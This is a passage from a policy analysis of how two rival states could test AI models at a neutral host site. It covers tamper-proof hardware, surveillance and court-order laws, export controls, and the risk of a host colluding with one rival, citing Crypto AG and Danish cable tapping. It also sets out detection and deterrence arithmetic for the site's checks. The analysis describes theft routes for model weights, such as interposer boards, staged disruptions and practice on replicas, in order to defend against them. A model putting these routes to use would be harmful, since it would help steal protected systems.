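### Defences that don't need the host's goodwill

The most useful defence is for both rivals to watch the machines together from manufacture to destruction. Each could buy more servers than it needs and let the other choose which ones to install. Joint monitoring would continue while the equipment is in storage, and even a short gap would be enough to reject a server.

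Better enclosures could reduce the dependence on human attention. Scher and Thiergart describe a casing that destroys the chip inside if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought one version of the wider design could be ready in less than two years and fit existing chips. AMD announced tamper-resistant chips in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These are small processors for equipment outside data centres, so they couldn't run A's model, but one might protect the key. A and B would still have to trust the manufacturer.

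The power meter is easier to deal with. Two servers with eight chips each need about 20 kilowatts, or perhaps 30 with cooling. A 3-megawatt-hour battery in a shipping container could run them for about four days with the mains cable unplugged. H would see only the battery charging between tests. A metal-lined room and a wide, empty strip inside the fence would weaken the radio signals.

A and B can also limit how long the weights can be stolen. The machines already erase them after each test, and the key should arrive only after both teams have inspected and locked the hall. If the model is readable at the site for four days a year, H needs a working device in place on those four days.

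Decoys would make spying easier to detect. B could connect a controller to the internet as bait and include a question about an invented flaw in it. If someone later tried to exploit that flaw, B would know that its questions had leaked. It wouldn't know whether H or A was responsible, so it should use different flaws in the copies that different parties handle. Detecting theft would be harder for A, because it couldn't observe a state running a stolen model in secret.

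## Could a law or a court order reach the models?

Guards and decoys protect a site against people who break the law, but a court, agency or government can use the law to order someone to open a door, hand over a file or change a program. Anyone who refuses risks a fine or prison. The order can come from A or B as well as H, because companies and citizens usually remain subject to their home state's law while they work abroad.

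SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, kept a copy of its data in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury served subpoenas there for records that included European transfers. After this became public in 2006, SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages between European banks in the United States, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the European Union, which took effect in 2010. Moving the data helped because SWIFT was not American, since an American company could have received the same order wherever it kept its machines.

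### Who could receive an order

| Recipient | What an order could demand | Does immunity granted by H help? |
|---|---|---|
| Site authority | Drives, logs, keys | Yes, in H |
| Private data-centre operator | Passwords, service records, access to the servers | Only for the authority's own property, and only in H |
| Cloud or telecom provider | Copies of traffic, customer records | It protects the authority's official messages in H, but not the provider's own records |
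| Chip vendor | A signing key, altered chip software | No |
| Individual employee | A password, help during the next shift | For official acts, in H; not in the employee's home country |

An authority with immunities like those in Vienna could lawfully refuse an order from H's courts. It could also waive its immunity in a lawsuit without risking the machines, because under a rule like section 24 of the CTBTO agreement, the waiver wouldn't let the other side seize its property. A builder, for example, could sue over an unpaid bill but couldn't seize a server.

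None of this binds a court in A or B, so each rival would also have to grant the authority immunity at home. In the United States, a 1945 law lets the president grant immunity to international organisations that the country has joined under a treaty or an act of Congress. Their archives are then inviolable, and their property is immune from search and confiscation. A two-state commission might qualify, but a later president could withdraw the status.

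Private companies can ask for court orders too. An American developer who believes that A distilled its model might sue in H and ask the court to hold A's drive as evidence. The authority could refuse to give up a drive in its care, but that protection wouldn't cover a drive in an engineer's hotel room.

The authority has some choice over its telecom provider. Section 10 of the CTBTO agreement lets the commission obtain communication links from any source instead of using an Austrian network. A site with the same right could avoid H's telecom companies by using a satellite link. The satellite company would still be subject to its home state's laws, and the largest provider, Starlink, is American.

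A court order to the chip vendor is the hardest to protect against. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel this. A similar order might require an American chip maker to sign an altered version of the software inside the chip. A and B can block later changes by refusing all updates after their joint inspection, but they would still have to trust the software the vendor originally shipped.

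### Swiss law

Article 26 of the Swiss Confederation's *Federal Act of 25 September 2015 on the Intelligence Service* (2015) allows the Swiss intelligence service to intercept telecommunications, break into computers, bug private places and search premises, all without telling the person concerned. The Federal Administrative Court has to approve each measure, and then the defence minister has to agree (save.ch, *Revision of the Intelligence Service Act*). Inviolability would rule out a search of the machine hall but wouldn't protect a flat rented by an engineer without diplomatic status.

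Article 39 of the Swiss Confederation's Act separately lets the service have cross-border cable signals recorded and searched for information about events abroad. The service may not use a signal if both the sender and the recipient are in Switzerland, so A could bring its key to its embassy in Bern and send it to the site from there. But the recording service may still capture such a signal if it can't separate it in time, and has to destroy it only once it establishes where it came from. Article 26 also allows interception inside the country, so sending the key by courier would be safer.

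Article 43 of the Swiss Confederation's Act requires cable operators and telecom providers to help with the technical side of this surveillance and to remove any encryption they added. They can't remove encryption that A applied before the message reached them, so A loses little if it never relies on the provider's encryption.

In November 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that radio and cable surveillance in its current form violates the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. The court criticised weak supervision, the lack of an effective remedy, and missing protection for journalists' sources and lawyers' clients (*Bulk interception of cross-border communication is not compatible with fundamental rights*, 2025). It gave parliament five years to fix the law, and the parties could appeal. Unless a higher court or parliament acts sooner, the surveillance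 can continue until about the end of 2030.

The government promised a bill on the ruling for autumn 2026 (Netzwoche, *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen*, 2025). A separate revision of the Act is further along. The lower house approved it by 111 votes to 40 in June 2026 (bluewin, *Intelligence service law clears first hurdle*, 2026), and the upper house backed wider powers in principle in September (Diemer, *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst*, 2026). The government's version would extend the covert measures to violent extremism and let the court renew cable surveillance orders for six months at a time. Anyone opening a site in Switzerland in 2027 should expect the intelligence service to have at least its present powers.

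Switzerland also has a surveillance law for criminal cases. *Frequently Asked Questions*, published by PTSS, the federal office that handles surveillance requests, lists who must cooperate, including operators of internal telecommunications networks. That category might cover a site authority if it had no immunity. A planned revision of the accompanying ordinance would redefine providers' duties. Bodoky (2026), in *VÜPF revision*, reported in February that after heavy criticism the justice department ordered an outside review of the revision's effects, and the government began preparing a second consultation. The Internet Society's *Positive Development in Swiss Surveillance (VÜPF and VD-ÜPF) Framework Debate* adds that the government confirmed that the duty to remove encryption does not apply to end-to-end encryption in messaging services. That assurance doesn't mention files of model weights.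 A and B should avoid the question of whether the duty applies to those files by never giving a Swiss provider a key.

### Austrian and Singaporean law

Austria's newest power, under a 2025 law, lets its domestic intelligence service bypass the provider by placing software on a suspect's device and reading messages there, before encryption or after decryption. *Neue Ermittlungsmassnahmen* (2025), in the interior ministry's magazine Öffentliche Sicherheit, reports that an approval lasts at most three months, the service must log every use, and a legal protection commissioner must check the software before its first use.

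Two opposition parties, the FPÖ and the Greens, challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, which held a hearing in June 2026 (Kurier's *Kommt Messenger-Überwachung?* (2026)). The court was still deliberating on 12 November, according to Grüne's *Zadić/Zorba* (2026), a press release by the Greens. The release also says that the responsible state secretary expects the software to be ready by the end of March 2027 and won't name the product. The Greens point out that the court has struck down such a law before.

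For a site near Vienna, the main exposure would be the engineers' phones. However Austria's Constitutional Court rules on state malware, a phone should never hold a password for the site or a photograph of the hall. heise online's *State malware comes before the Constitutional Court of Austria* quotes a wider objection from FPÖ politician Christian Hafenecker, that the government has an interest in keeping security holes open. If Austria's service used a hole in common software to read phones, Austria might be slow to warn a site that used the same software.

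In Singapore, police investigating an arrestable offence can search a computer under section 39 of the Criminal Procedure Code. Section 40 lets them require a person to hand over decryption information if the public prosecutor authorises it. Neither step needs a judge's warrant, and refusing can mean up to three years in prison. An authority with legal immunity could refuse, but a local technician who held half a key might give in to the threat of prison.

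Singapore could also enter the site under the Cybersecurity Act 2018. The Act lets investigators of a serious cyber incident go into premises, inspect computers and copy data, and it lets a minister order emergency measures for national security. An intrusion alarm could therefore lead to a search by the officials whom A and B most want to keep out. The order granting immunity should exclude these powers by name. It could instead require the authority to report an intrusion and disconnect the site.

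### Orders from Washington and Beijing

The rivals' laws can still apply to their companies in the host country. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. Microsoft contested it and won on appeal in 2016. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case. The Act requires providers of communication and remote computing services to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad.

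Under the Act, prosecutors normally need a warrant based on evidence of a crime to get the content of stored files. The Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt files, so a provider that only stores encrypted files can hand them over only in encrypted form. The Act covers services offered to the public, so a company that repairs servers at one closed site may fall outside it. Prosecutors could still try an ordinary subpoena, and US courts sometimes order companies to produce documents even where a foreign law forbids it.

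Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners outside the country without evidence of a crime. It can compel American providers to help, under yearly approvals from a secret court. Chinese engineers at a site in Geneva could be lawful targets. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other service companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which seems to cover a server maintenance firm. The Justice Department promised to apply the new definition to only one type of company, which it kept secret, but a later administration might read it more broadly. It is also uncertain whether a directive to a provider could cover equipment at a site abroad.

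The 2024 renewal of section 702 ran for two years, to April 2026. Congress can change or revive the power during the life of the site, so its expiry date is a poor basis for choosing a contractor. A and B should plan as if some version of the power were in force.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep it secret, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The telecom company Huawei has relied on a law firm's opinion that the law doesn't apply to its foreign subsidiaries. The text doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries, so this reading is possible. But the duty applies to citizens, and a Chinese company can't resist in courts comparable to the ones Microsoft used, so A would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

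The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when Chinese security agencies collect data. It also forbids people in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without approval. A Chinese contractor that keeps its service logs in Shanghai could therefore have to show them to those agencies, but need approval before sharing them with H's police after a theft.

These laws matter because so many data centres have a foreign operator. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024. It lists the home country of the company that ran each project or provided its cloud service, and weights the projects by reported investment as a rough stand-in for computing power.

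| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country itself | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Any other country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues estimated that the United States might claim authority over about 76 per cent of the world's computing. They started with the 54 per cent that another firm's count places on American soil, then added 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. The estimate could be too low because it treats every unidentified operator as non-American, or too high because Chinese projects are underreported. A legal claim is also weaker than control, since the study explains that the outcome depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

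The fourth row of the table is the most discouraging for a neutral site. The natural choice of operator would be a company from outside both rival states and the host country, but such companies ran almost none of the AI investment in the sample. But a site with two servers doesn't need a company that can run a giant data centre, so more firms are suitable than one would infer from these figures.

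### Export licences for chips and weights

Export controls, a separate body of law, determine whether the equipment and the model may be sent to H. Austria promised in its seat agreement with the CTBTO commission not to restrict the commission's equipment, but that promise binds only Austria. US export rules still apply to an American chip wherever it goes.

American export rules also apply to many chips made elsewhere with American technology, such as those that Taiwan's TSMC makes for Nvidia. If someone later moves a chip from H to China, American law treats this as a re-export that may need its own licence. The rules are hard to avoid with AI hardware. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed AI chips in every AI project for which they had chip information.

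Since October 2023, the licensing rules for advanced AI chips have depended on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination. An American laboratory in Vienna could receive a controlled chip without a licence, but the Vienna branch of a Chinese company would need one. A joint commission with its seat in H does not clearly fit either case, so a written authorisation is advisable. It is more advisable still since the US Commerce Department tightened the rules in November 2026 to cover Chinese use of overseas data centres. The authorisation should name the site, its users and the tests, and should be in place before anyone buys the hardware.

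In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, because their makers had probably used American technology without permission. If A and B ran the same test on both countries' chips to catch a falsified result, the American engineers might need permission to switch on the Chinese machine. The Chinese team couldn't take advanced American chips home without a licence, so the site should plan to destroy them.

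The rules for weights have changed more often. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. Since then the government has also acted against individual models, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in its June 2026 order. Sending the weights of Mythos 5 to H would almost certainly need the government's approval. A's developer might not need a licence to send H the weights of a model that isn't under such an order, but the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by letter.

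Encryption can change when the export happens. Under American rules since 2016, sending unclassified technology or software abroad doesn't count as an export if it is suitably encrypted end to end and the sender doesn't intend to store it in China, Russia or certain other countries. Giving someone the key can count as an export. A's encrypted drive might therefore cross H's border without a licence, unless an order on that model forbids it. The developer would still need any required licence before unlocking the weights at the site. B's engineers also must not see the weights, since showing controlled technology to foreigners can require a licence.

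China has its own list of technologies that need approval for export, and in 2020 it added several kinds of AI, including recommendation algorithms and speech interfaces. It is unclear whether the list covers an unreleased general-purpose model, so a Chinese developer would be wise to ask first. Data that the government classes as important also needs a security assessment before it leaves the country. In both countries, the government that signs the site agreement also grants the permission, so the agreement should oblige each side to issue its licences by a fixed date. Otherwise either government could block a test it had agreed to by leaving its developer's application unanswered.

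### When the maintenance firm is from B

Suppose the site authority hires M, a company headquartered in B, to maintain the servers. M has technicians in H, a remote connection for diagnosing faults, and a contract that forbids it to copy anything. An agency in B wants A's weights and serves M with a secret order.

| What the order demands | Immunity | Encryption | A contractor from outside B |
|---|---|---|---|
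| Service records at M's head office | Helps only if B recognises them as the authority's archives | Little help, because M has to read its own records | Keeps the records out of B |
| A faulty drive that M took away for repair | Protects the drive in H, and in B only if B agreed | Keeps the weights unreadable if M has no key | Keeps the drive out of B |
| A login through the remote connection | Doesn't stop M from connecting | Little help while the model is running | Removes B's direct hold on the firm |
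| A device fitted during a repair visit | Doesn't stop the technician | Weak, because the device attacks the protected chip | Removes B's direct hold on the firm |

Because of H's immunities, B can't ask H's courts to enforce the order against the authority, and B's agents can't serve papers in the machine hall. With the CTBTO wording, the authority's drive is also immune from legal process even while it is on M's workbench in H. The authority could also rent M an office inside the protected premises, as section 3 of the CTBTO agreement allows, so that H's police couldn't seize M's papers there. But B's order goes to M's directors in B, where a treaty with H gives them no defence.

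M might face punishment whether or not it obeys the order. Switzerland makes it a crime to carry out official acts for a foreign state on its soil without permission, so a technician who collected evidence there for B could go to prison. That gives M an argument against the order in an American court, and the technician a reason to refuse. But A can't count on the argument succeeding or the technician refusing, especially if the technician expects nobody to notice.

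Encryption is most useful for equipment that leaves the hall. It protects much less when M's technician stands at a machine that will soon hold the readable weights, because a cheap device can defeat the chip's protection. An order could also require M to keep it secret, so a contract clause obliging M to report any order would fail when A needed it. M could instead sign a monthly statement that it had received no orders and stop signing if it received one, but a court might treat its silence as a forbidden disclosure.

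Replacing M with a company from H would remove B's leverage but give H leverage instead. A company from a fourth state is better, provided that its parent company, lenders and senior staff have no ties to either rival. A large office in New York or Shanghai would be enough to give one of them leverage.

The simplest solution is to give no outside company access to the servers. Site staff could swap a faulty server for a spare and shred the old one while A and B watched. A server with eight H100 chips cost roughly $300,000 when new, so two spares would add about $600,000, which is little compared with the value of the model. There should be no remote connection. M could keep a contract for the cooling plant outside the hall. An order from B would then yield only pump records, which might show when the tests took place unless the pumps ran at the same speed every day.

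## What if the host secretly helps one rival?

B can put legal pressure on a maintenance firm, but it would gain much more from a secret agreement with H, the host. Such collusion is the hardest threat to defend against because it combines H's control of customs, the police and the power supply with B's engineers, who know the machines and are in the machine hall every day. Acting alone, H has no authorised people in the hall, and B controls nothing outside the fence.

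Suppose H secretly helps B steal A's model weights. B's engineers need a few minutes alone with a server and an interposer, a small circuit board that defeats a chip's protection. H's customs officers can let the board into the country, and its police can delay A's inspectors on their way to a delivery. A can reject any server its inspectors lose sight of, but H could keep causing disruptions, such as visa problems and false fire alarms, until A had to accept some gaps in its monitoring or never finish a test. If A later found the board, it would have to rely on H's police to investigate.

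A might also work with H to get B's questions, and this may be easier because the questions are so small. If A is the United States, its companies also designed the chips.

The defences against a dishonest host rely mostly on A and B watching the machines together. If B is helping H, half of the people on watch are helping with the theft, and A can rely only on what its own staff see.

### Crypto AG

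The best-documented case of such a partnership is Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland, that made encryption machines and sold them to governments around the world. In 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. The company sold some customers machines with weak encryption that the owners could break. Swissinfo's *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm* reports that the spying targeted more than 100 countries and allegedly continued until at least 2018.

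The main public account of Switzerland's part is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), by the GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services. The report found that the company's former head of research told the Swiss police in 1977 who the owners were. The army's signals office didn't obtain a suspect machine until 1982. A year later it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit didn't match the user manual.

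In autumn 1993 the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned from reliable sources that foreign services were behind the company. It then collected technical details and customer lists so that it could read the weak machines' messages too. The police began another inquiry in 1994, after Iran had held one of the company's salesmen for nine months on suspicion of spying. The intelligence service told the police it had no sign that foreign services were behind the company. The police interviewed 21 people and gave up in 1995 without identifying the owners.

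The Swiss service later secured its access to the technical information with the Americans' consent. GPDel concluded that this amounted to cooperation and made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did. GPDel also considered it obvious that the Americans knew how Swiss complicity helped protect their operation. Only the head of the Swiss service and one or two others in it knew at any time, and no defence minister learned of the operation until August 2019.

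The delegation's reading of current law matters more for a future site than the history does. According to the delegation, the Swiss service may use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information about other countries, and the foreign service's work then no longer counts as illegal espionage. Swiss law also does not require the service to treat all foreign states equally. But the delegation insisted that the government weigh the political consequences first. In its reply, Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), the Swiss government agreed to define which intelligence activities it wants to hear about and which need its approval.

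Exposure seems to have harmed Switzerland little. Federal police seized nearly 400 machines from two successor companies, but prosecutors dropped the case in December 2020, and the companies had their export licences back by the end of that month. The Swiss government said that the affair did no harm to the country's credibility and that other countries hardly reacted. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but Swissinfo also found hardly any official reaction abroad. Swissinfo suggested that the states under surveillance kept quiet because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. A government that lost its most valuable AI model might keep quiet for the same reason.

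### A cable under Copenhagen

Denmark's reported cooperation with the NSA is a simpler example of a host supplying access and a partner supplying skill. *Danish military intelligence uses XKEYSCORE to tap cables* (2020) recounts how it began, based on reporting in the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*. In the mid-1990s the NSA discovered that a cable under Copenhagen carried calls and messages to and from countries such as China and Russia. It could hardly tap the cable without Danish help, so it asked Denmark's foreign intelligence service for access.

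Denmark benefited too. The system mainly produced intelligence on terrorist plots and Russia, according to The National's *Media investigation reveals Danish secret service helped US spy on European allies*. But in May 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that the NSA had also used it against Denmark's neighbours between 2012 and 2014. The targets included German chancellor Angela Merkel and her foreign minister (The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark allows NSA espionage via Danish cables* (2021)), as well as Norwegian and Swedish leaders.

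Nine sources with access to classified information told DR about an internal report that the Danish service's leaders received in May 2015 (The Times of Israel's *US reported to have spied on Merkel, European allies with Danish help*). The defence minister condemned eavesdropping on close allies but didn't confirm the story (DW's *Germany, France demand answers on US-Danish spying scandal*). The Local reported that it was unclear whether Denmark had authorised the use of the system against its neighbours. In December 2021 a Danish commission of inquiry into complaints by the service's watchdog found no grounds for criticism, but most of its report is secret.

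If Denmark didn't authorise the spying, the case still shows that a host can give a partner access for one purpose and lose control of how the partner uses it. H might share a cable tap with A's intelligence service to catch terrorists, and A could use the same tap to follow B's delegation.

### How much neutrality promises

Legal neutrality is mainly about war. When asked whether the Crypto AG affair had broken the Hague Convention of 1907, which sets out the duties of neutral states, the Swiss government answered that the relevant article restricts warring parties and didn't apply. A neutral state can therefore share intelligence with one rival in peacetime and still call itself neutral. A and B should use the host-country agreement to forbid H's intelligence service from working with either of them against the site.

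A neutral reputation can even make a country more attractive to spies. The GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, observed that foreign services may want a Swiss company as cover because customers abroad trust Switzerland. That trust helped two NATO members, the United States and Germany, for the first 23 years after their intelligence services bought the Swiss company Crypto AG, apparently without the Swiss intelligence service knowing.

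Neither case shows that a host would break a treaty with the two states it was deceiving. Crypto AG's customers bought machines from a company and had no agreement with Switzerland about their security. They also had no staff in the factory, whereas A and B would have people in the machine hall. Denmark is a NATO member and has never claimed to be neutral between the United States and its rivals, so its case shows how a host could help one side, not whether a neutral state would. Both cases do suggest that H's foreign minister could sign the agreement in good faith while a few officials elsewhere in the government were breaking it.

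### Who should be able to open the system?

A and B could divide the key that unlocks the machines among several parties. If they split it into three shares, they could require either any two shares or all three to rebuild it.

| Who must agree to open the system | Benefit | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B and H | Work can continue if one party walks out | A and H together defeat B, or B and H defeat A |
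| All three | No two parties can open it alone | H can block every test |
| A and B only | H has no vote to sell | H keeps its physical access |

The two-of-three rule, which makes H the referee, is the worst choice if H might be dishonest, because a rival that wins over H no longer needs the other rival's consent. Requiring all three shares prevents this but gives H a veto, which H could use to collude with one rival without anyone stealing anything. If A didn't want a particular model tested, for example, H could find a fault in the paperwork whenever that model was due.

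The last rule is the best of the three because, if A and B each hold half of the key, H has no share to use on either rival's behalf. But a thief with an interposer can wait until both rivals have lawfully unlocked the machine and then read the weights while the test runs. Splitting the key controls when a test starts, but it doesn't stop H from letting the thief into the server room or the interposer through customs.

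If H has the right to cut the outside cables in an emergency, it could also use that right to veto a test. A and B would have to treat any test interrupted this way as failed and repeat it elsewhere.

### How many checks are enough?

No arrangement of keys rules out theft, so the rivals also have to deter it. Aumann and Lindell (2009) introduced the idea of the covert adversary in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. They were designing computer protocols but thought the idea also applied to diplomacy and politics. In their model, honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor.

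Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* applies the idea to agreements between rival states. As with a host acting alone, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from exposure exceeds the gain.

Suppose H gains 100 from a theft and loses 500 if it is exposed. To deter H, the chance of detection must be above 100/500, or 20 per cent. Suppose also that each check at the site, such as a search at the door or an inspection of a server, has a 5 per cent chance of catching the theft. If the checks are independent, the chance that n checks all miss it is 0.95^n. Four checks would catch the theft 18.5 per cent of the time and five would catch it 22.6 per cent of the time, so the site needs at least five.

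This assumes that A can prove who did it. If A can prove it only half the time, H's expected loss falls by half, so the chance of detection has to be above 40 per cent. That takes ten checks, which together give a 40.1 per cent chance.

The number of checks needed also depends on whether thieves who are caught keep what they took. Aumann and Lindell compare letting them keep it to letting a caught bank robber keep the stolen money, which makes robbery more tempting. If an alarm at the site erases the copy before it leaves the building, the thieves gain 100 only if nobody detects them, so fewer checks are enough.

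| How often A can fix the blame | Checks needed if the thieves keep the copy | Checks needed if detection destroys the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 4 |
| Half the time | 10 | 7 |
| A quarter of the time | 32 | 12 |
| A fifth of the time | No number is enough | 14 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. When blame is hard to assign, extra checks soon become impractical, and preventing the copy from leaving becomes much more valuable.

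Collusion also raises H's gain, since B may value A's weights far more than H does and can pay H for its help. If a payment raises H's gain from 100 to 300, the chance of detection has to be above 60 per cent to deter it. H would have to face eighteen checks instead of five, even if A could always prove H's guilt. H might also lose less than 500 from exposure, if Crypto AG is any guide. If that loss were below 100, even certain detection wouldn't deter H.

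### Two suspects and no proof

Collusion makes it harder for the victim to assign blame, because each partner can point to the other. Suppose A finds an interposer in a server. H says that its people have never been in the hall, which is true, and that one of B's engineers must have fitted the board. B says that H's customs officers had the crate for an hour. A also can't rule out a traitor on its own staff. If A punished both states, it would risk a crisis with B and lose its site in H on evidence that might be wrong.

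Often A wouldn't even have a circuit board to show. Cankaya notes that a failed check doesn't show whether an attack, a software error or a stray cosmic ray caused it. If the parties excuse every anomaly as a malfunction, cheats have little to fear, but if they treat every malfunction as cheating, the agreement won't last long. He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of error or malice. Reaching that finding would probably be hard. In 1983, the Swiss signals office's experts had a suspect machine in their own laboratory and still couldn't reach a verdict.

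Cryptographers have worked on a version of this problem. In the basic covert model, an honest participant who detects cheating can't prove it to a judge. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes this as a drawback that rules the model out for many practical uses. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), had already addressed it by adding a certificate that the honest participant can publish as proof. The certificate reveals nothing about that participant's secret data, and a dishonest participant can't forge one to frame someone. They believe participants would fear public humiliation or legal trouble so much that even a small chance of detection would then deter cheating.

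That works for cheating in digital messages, which the cheat has to sign, but a circuit board carries no signature. The nearest physical equivalent is a custody record for each server, with photographs of the inside, that A and B both sign whenever the server changes hands. If the board is absent from Tuesday's photograph and present in Thursday's, A has a short list of suspects. H's police shouldn't lead the inquiry, because Swiss intelligence misled the Swiss police about Crypto AG. A small panel from states outside the dispute, with the right to question H's customs officers, would be better.

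### When the checks fail together

The calculation of five or ten checks depends on each check being an independent chance to catch the thieves. Collusion between the host and one rival undermines that independence.

If B and H are stealing from A together, checks run by either of them give A no protection. If the site has ten checks and each rival runs five, A can rely only on its own five. For each rival to have ten checks it can rely on, the site needs twenty, with ten run by each.

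One event can also disable many checks at once. If H cuts the power, the cameras and door locks may fail together, and a false fire alarm would make the guards leave too. In the worst case, all five checks always succeed or fail together, so they catch a theft 5 per cent of the time, the same as a single check. H's expected loss is then 25, against a gain of 100.

Cankaya points out that attackers can also build a replica of a system and practise on it in secret until a method works reliably. B would know the layout of the hall because its engineers helped to design it, and H could provide an empty warehouse for the replica. A check that would catch a clumsy thief 5 per cent of the time might almost never catch one who has practised. A should therefore keep some details of its checks secret from B, such as the dates of surprise inspections or a private mark on a screw.

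A covert adversary that needs several sessions to steal A's model must avoid detection in every one. At the site's slower data limit of 1 megabit per second, copying the whole model would take about seven two-week sessions. A single check with a 5 per cent chance of detecting the theft in each session would have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it over all seven. B would not get these repeated chances to detect the theft of its questions, because they are small enough to leave in one session.

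### Guards, lots and a second host

Guards from both rivals are the most important remedy because only they give each side people it chose itself who can stop a test and erase the keys. A few guards from other countries would also help, mostly as witnesses whose account both A and B would find hard to dismiss. H or B could bribe them too, so they shouldn't replace any of the other guards.

Choosing machines at random costs little compared with the value of what it protects. Suppose the site has twenty servers and a test needs two. Just before the test, A and B draw lots to pick five servers for A to take apart, and then two for the test. Thieves who have altered one server have a 10 per cent chance that the test will run on it. To have a better than even chance of the test using an altered server, they would have to alter six, and A would then have an 87 per cent chance of taking apart at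 least one of them. Scrapping five servers would cost about $1.5 million.

H should have no part in the draw. A and B can each write a number from 1 to 20 in a sealed envelope, open both, add the numbers and subtract 20 if the total is above 20. If a server comes up twice, they repeat the draw. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. This method would expose an added circuit board but probably not an altered chip. It also wouldn't catch a device that B's engineer brings in after the draw.

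A second host would protect the test result better than it would protect the secrets. Suppose each host has a 10 per cent chance of secretly helping A, and A and B run the same test in both countries. If the hosts decide independently, there is only a 1 per cent chance that both are dishonest, so matching results would be good evidence. But the weights and questions would be in two countries, and the chance that at least one host is dishonest would rise from 10 to 19 per cent. The hosts might also not be independent, since A could approach both. A second building is probably more useful as an empty spare than as a place to repeat the test.

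Rotating the site among several countries would give H less time to recruit staff or practise an attack. But each new building gives another government's builders a chance to hide something in the walls, so A and B would have to inspect every site in advance. A fixed timetable would also weaken deterrence, because a host in its last month has little future business to lose and may decide to cheat. It would be better to choose the next site by lot and allow the same country to be chosen again.

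### Making the host pay

A and B could also require H to deposit a bond, which it would lose if it cheated. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (2022) sets out a similar cryptographic scheme for joint computations, in which participants pay deposits beforehand. If a cheat sees the result and then breaks off the computation, each honest participant receives compensation. But everyone can see a computation break off, whereas H could copy a file without leaving any such sign. The case study in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) relies on covert security with a proof of cheating that outsiders can check, and A would lack that proof.

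In the earlier example, where A can establish who is to blame half the time, a bond of 500 would double what H loses if exposed, from 500 to 1,000, and bring the number of checks back down from ten to five. But if the stolen model were worth $1 billion to H, the bond would have to be $5 billion. Few small states would deposit that much to host a building with two working servers. B could also secretly promise to repay whatever H lost.

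H could instead agree to lose part of the bond whenever anyone proves a leak from the site, whoever caused it. That would remove the need to establish who was to blame and give H a reason to watch both rivals. A would be tempted to stage a leak if it received the money, so the forfeited sum should go to a recipient with no connection to either rival, such as a UN relief fund. H would probably accept this only for a modest amount, perhaps a few years' rent.

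A fine on H's treasury might not deter the people who decide to cheat. The Swiss officials who knew about Crypto AG put their service's intelligence and its good relations with the Americans first, and the state would have borne the consequences of any scandal. In 2017 the head of the successor service refused to accept a written note about the company. To make that kind of ignorance harder to maintain, the agreement could require the head of H's intelligence service to sign a statement each year to H's prime minister, with copies to A and B, that the service had no operation with either rival involving the site. H's law would make a false statement a crime. If the head declined to sign, the site would close until the service explained why.

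## How do Switzerland, Austria and Singapore compare as hosts?

"Neutral" can describe a country's legal status or its reputation, and a country can have one without the other. A permanently neutral state has promised to stay out of other countries' wars. That promise would help if A and B went to war while their drives were in H, because H couldn't lawfully give either side military support and neither army could lawfully enter H. In peacetime, though, a neutral H can still buy A's fighter jets or depend on B's customers.

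For everyday testing, A and B need a host they can both accept, so a host's usefulness depends on the rival that trusts it less. If A trusted H completely but B hardly trusted it, B wouldn't send its questions. A country that both trusted moderately would be more useful.

A and B could judge a candidate on six criteria:

1. Legal status: whether H has bound itself to stay out of a war between A and B, and how easily it could change its mind.
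2. Ties to each rival: military cooperation, shared intelligence and trade.
3. Record as a host: whether rivals have met there, and whether H has protected secret technical work.
4. Technical capacity: power, data centres, chips and skilled staff.
5. AI institutions: whether anyone in H's government understands how to test a model.
6. Exposure to pressure: what A or B could do to H if it refused a favour.

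Legal status, ties and exposure to pressure should count most, because they affect whether H would spy or collude. Technical capacity matters less, because two servers need about 30 kilowatts with cooling, less than many supermarkets use, and A and B would bring the chips. H's AI institutions also matter less, since H is only meant to provide the site.

### Switzerland

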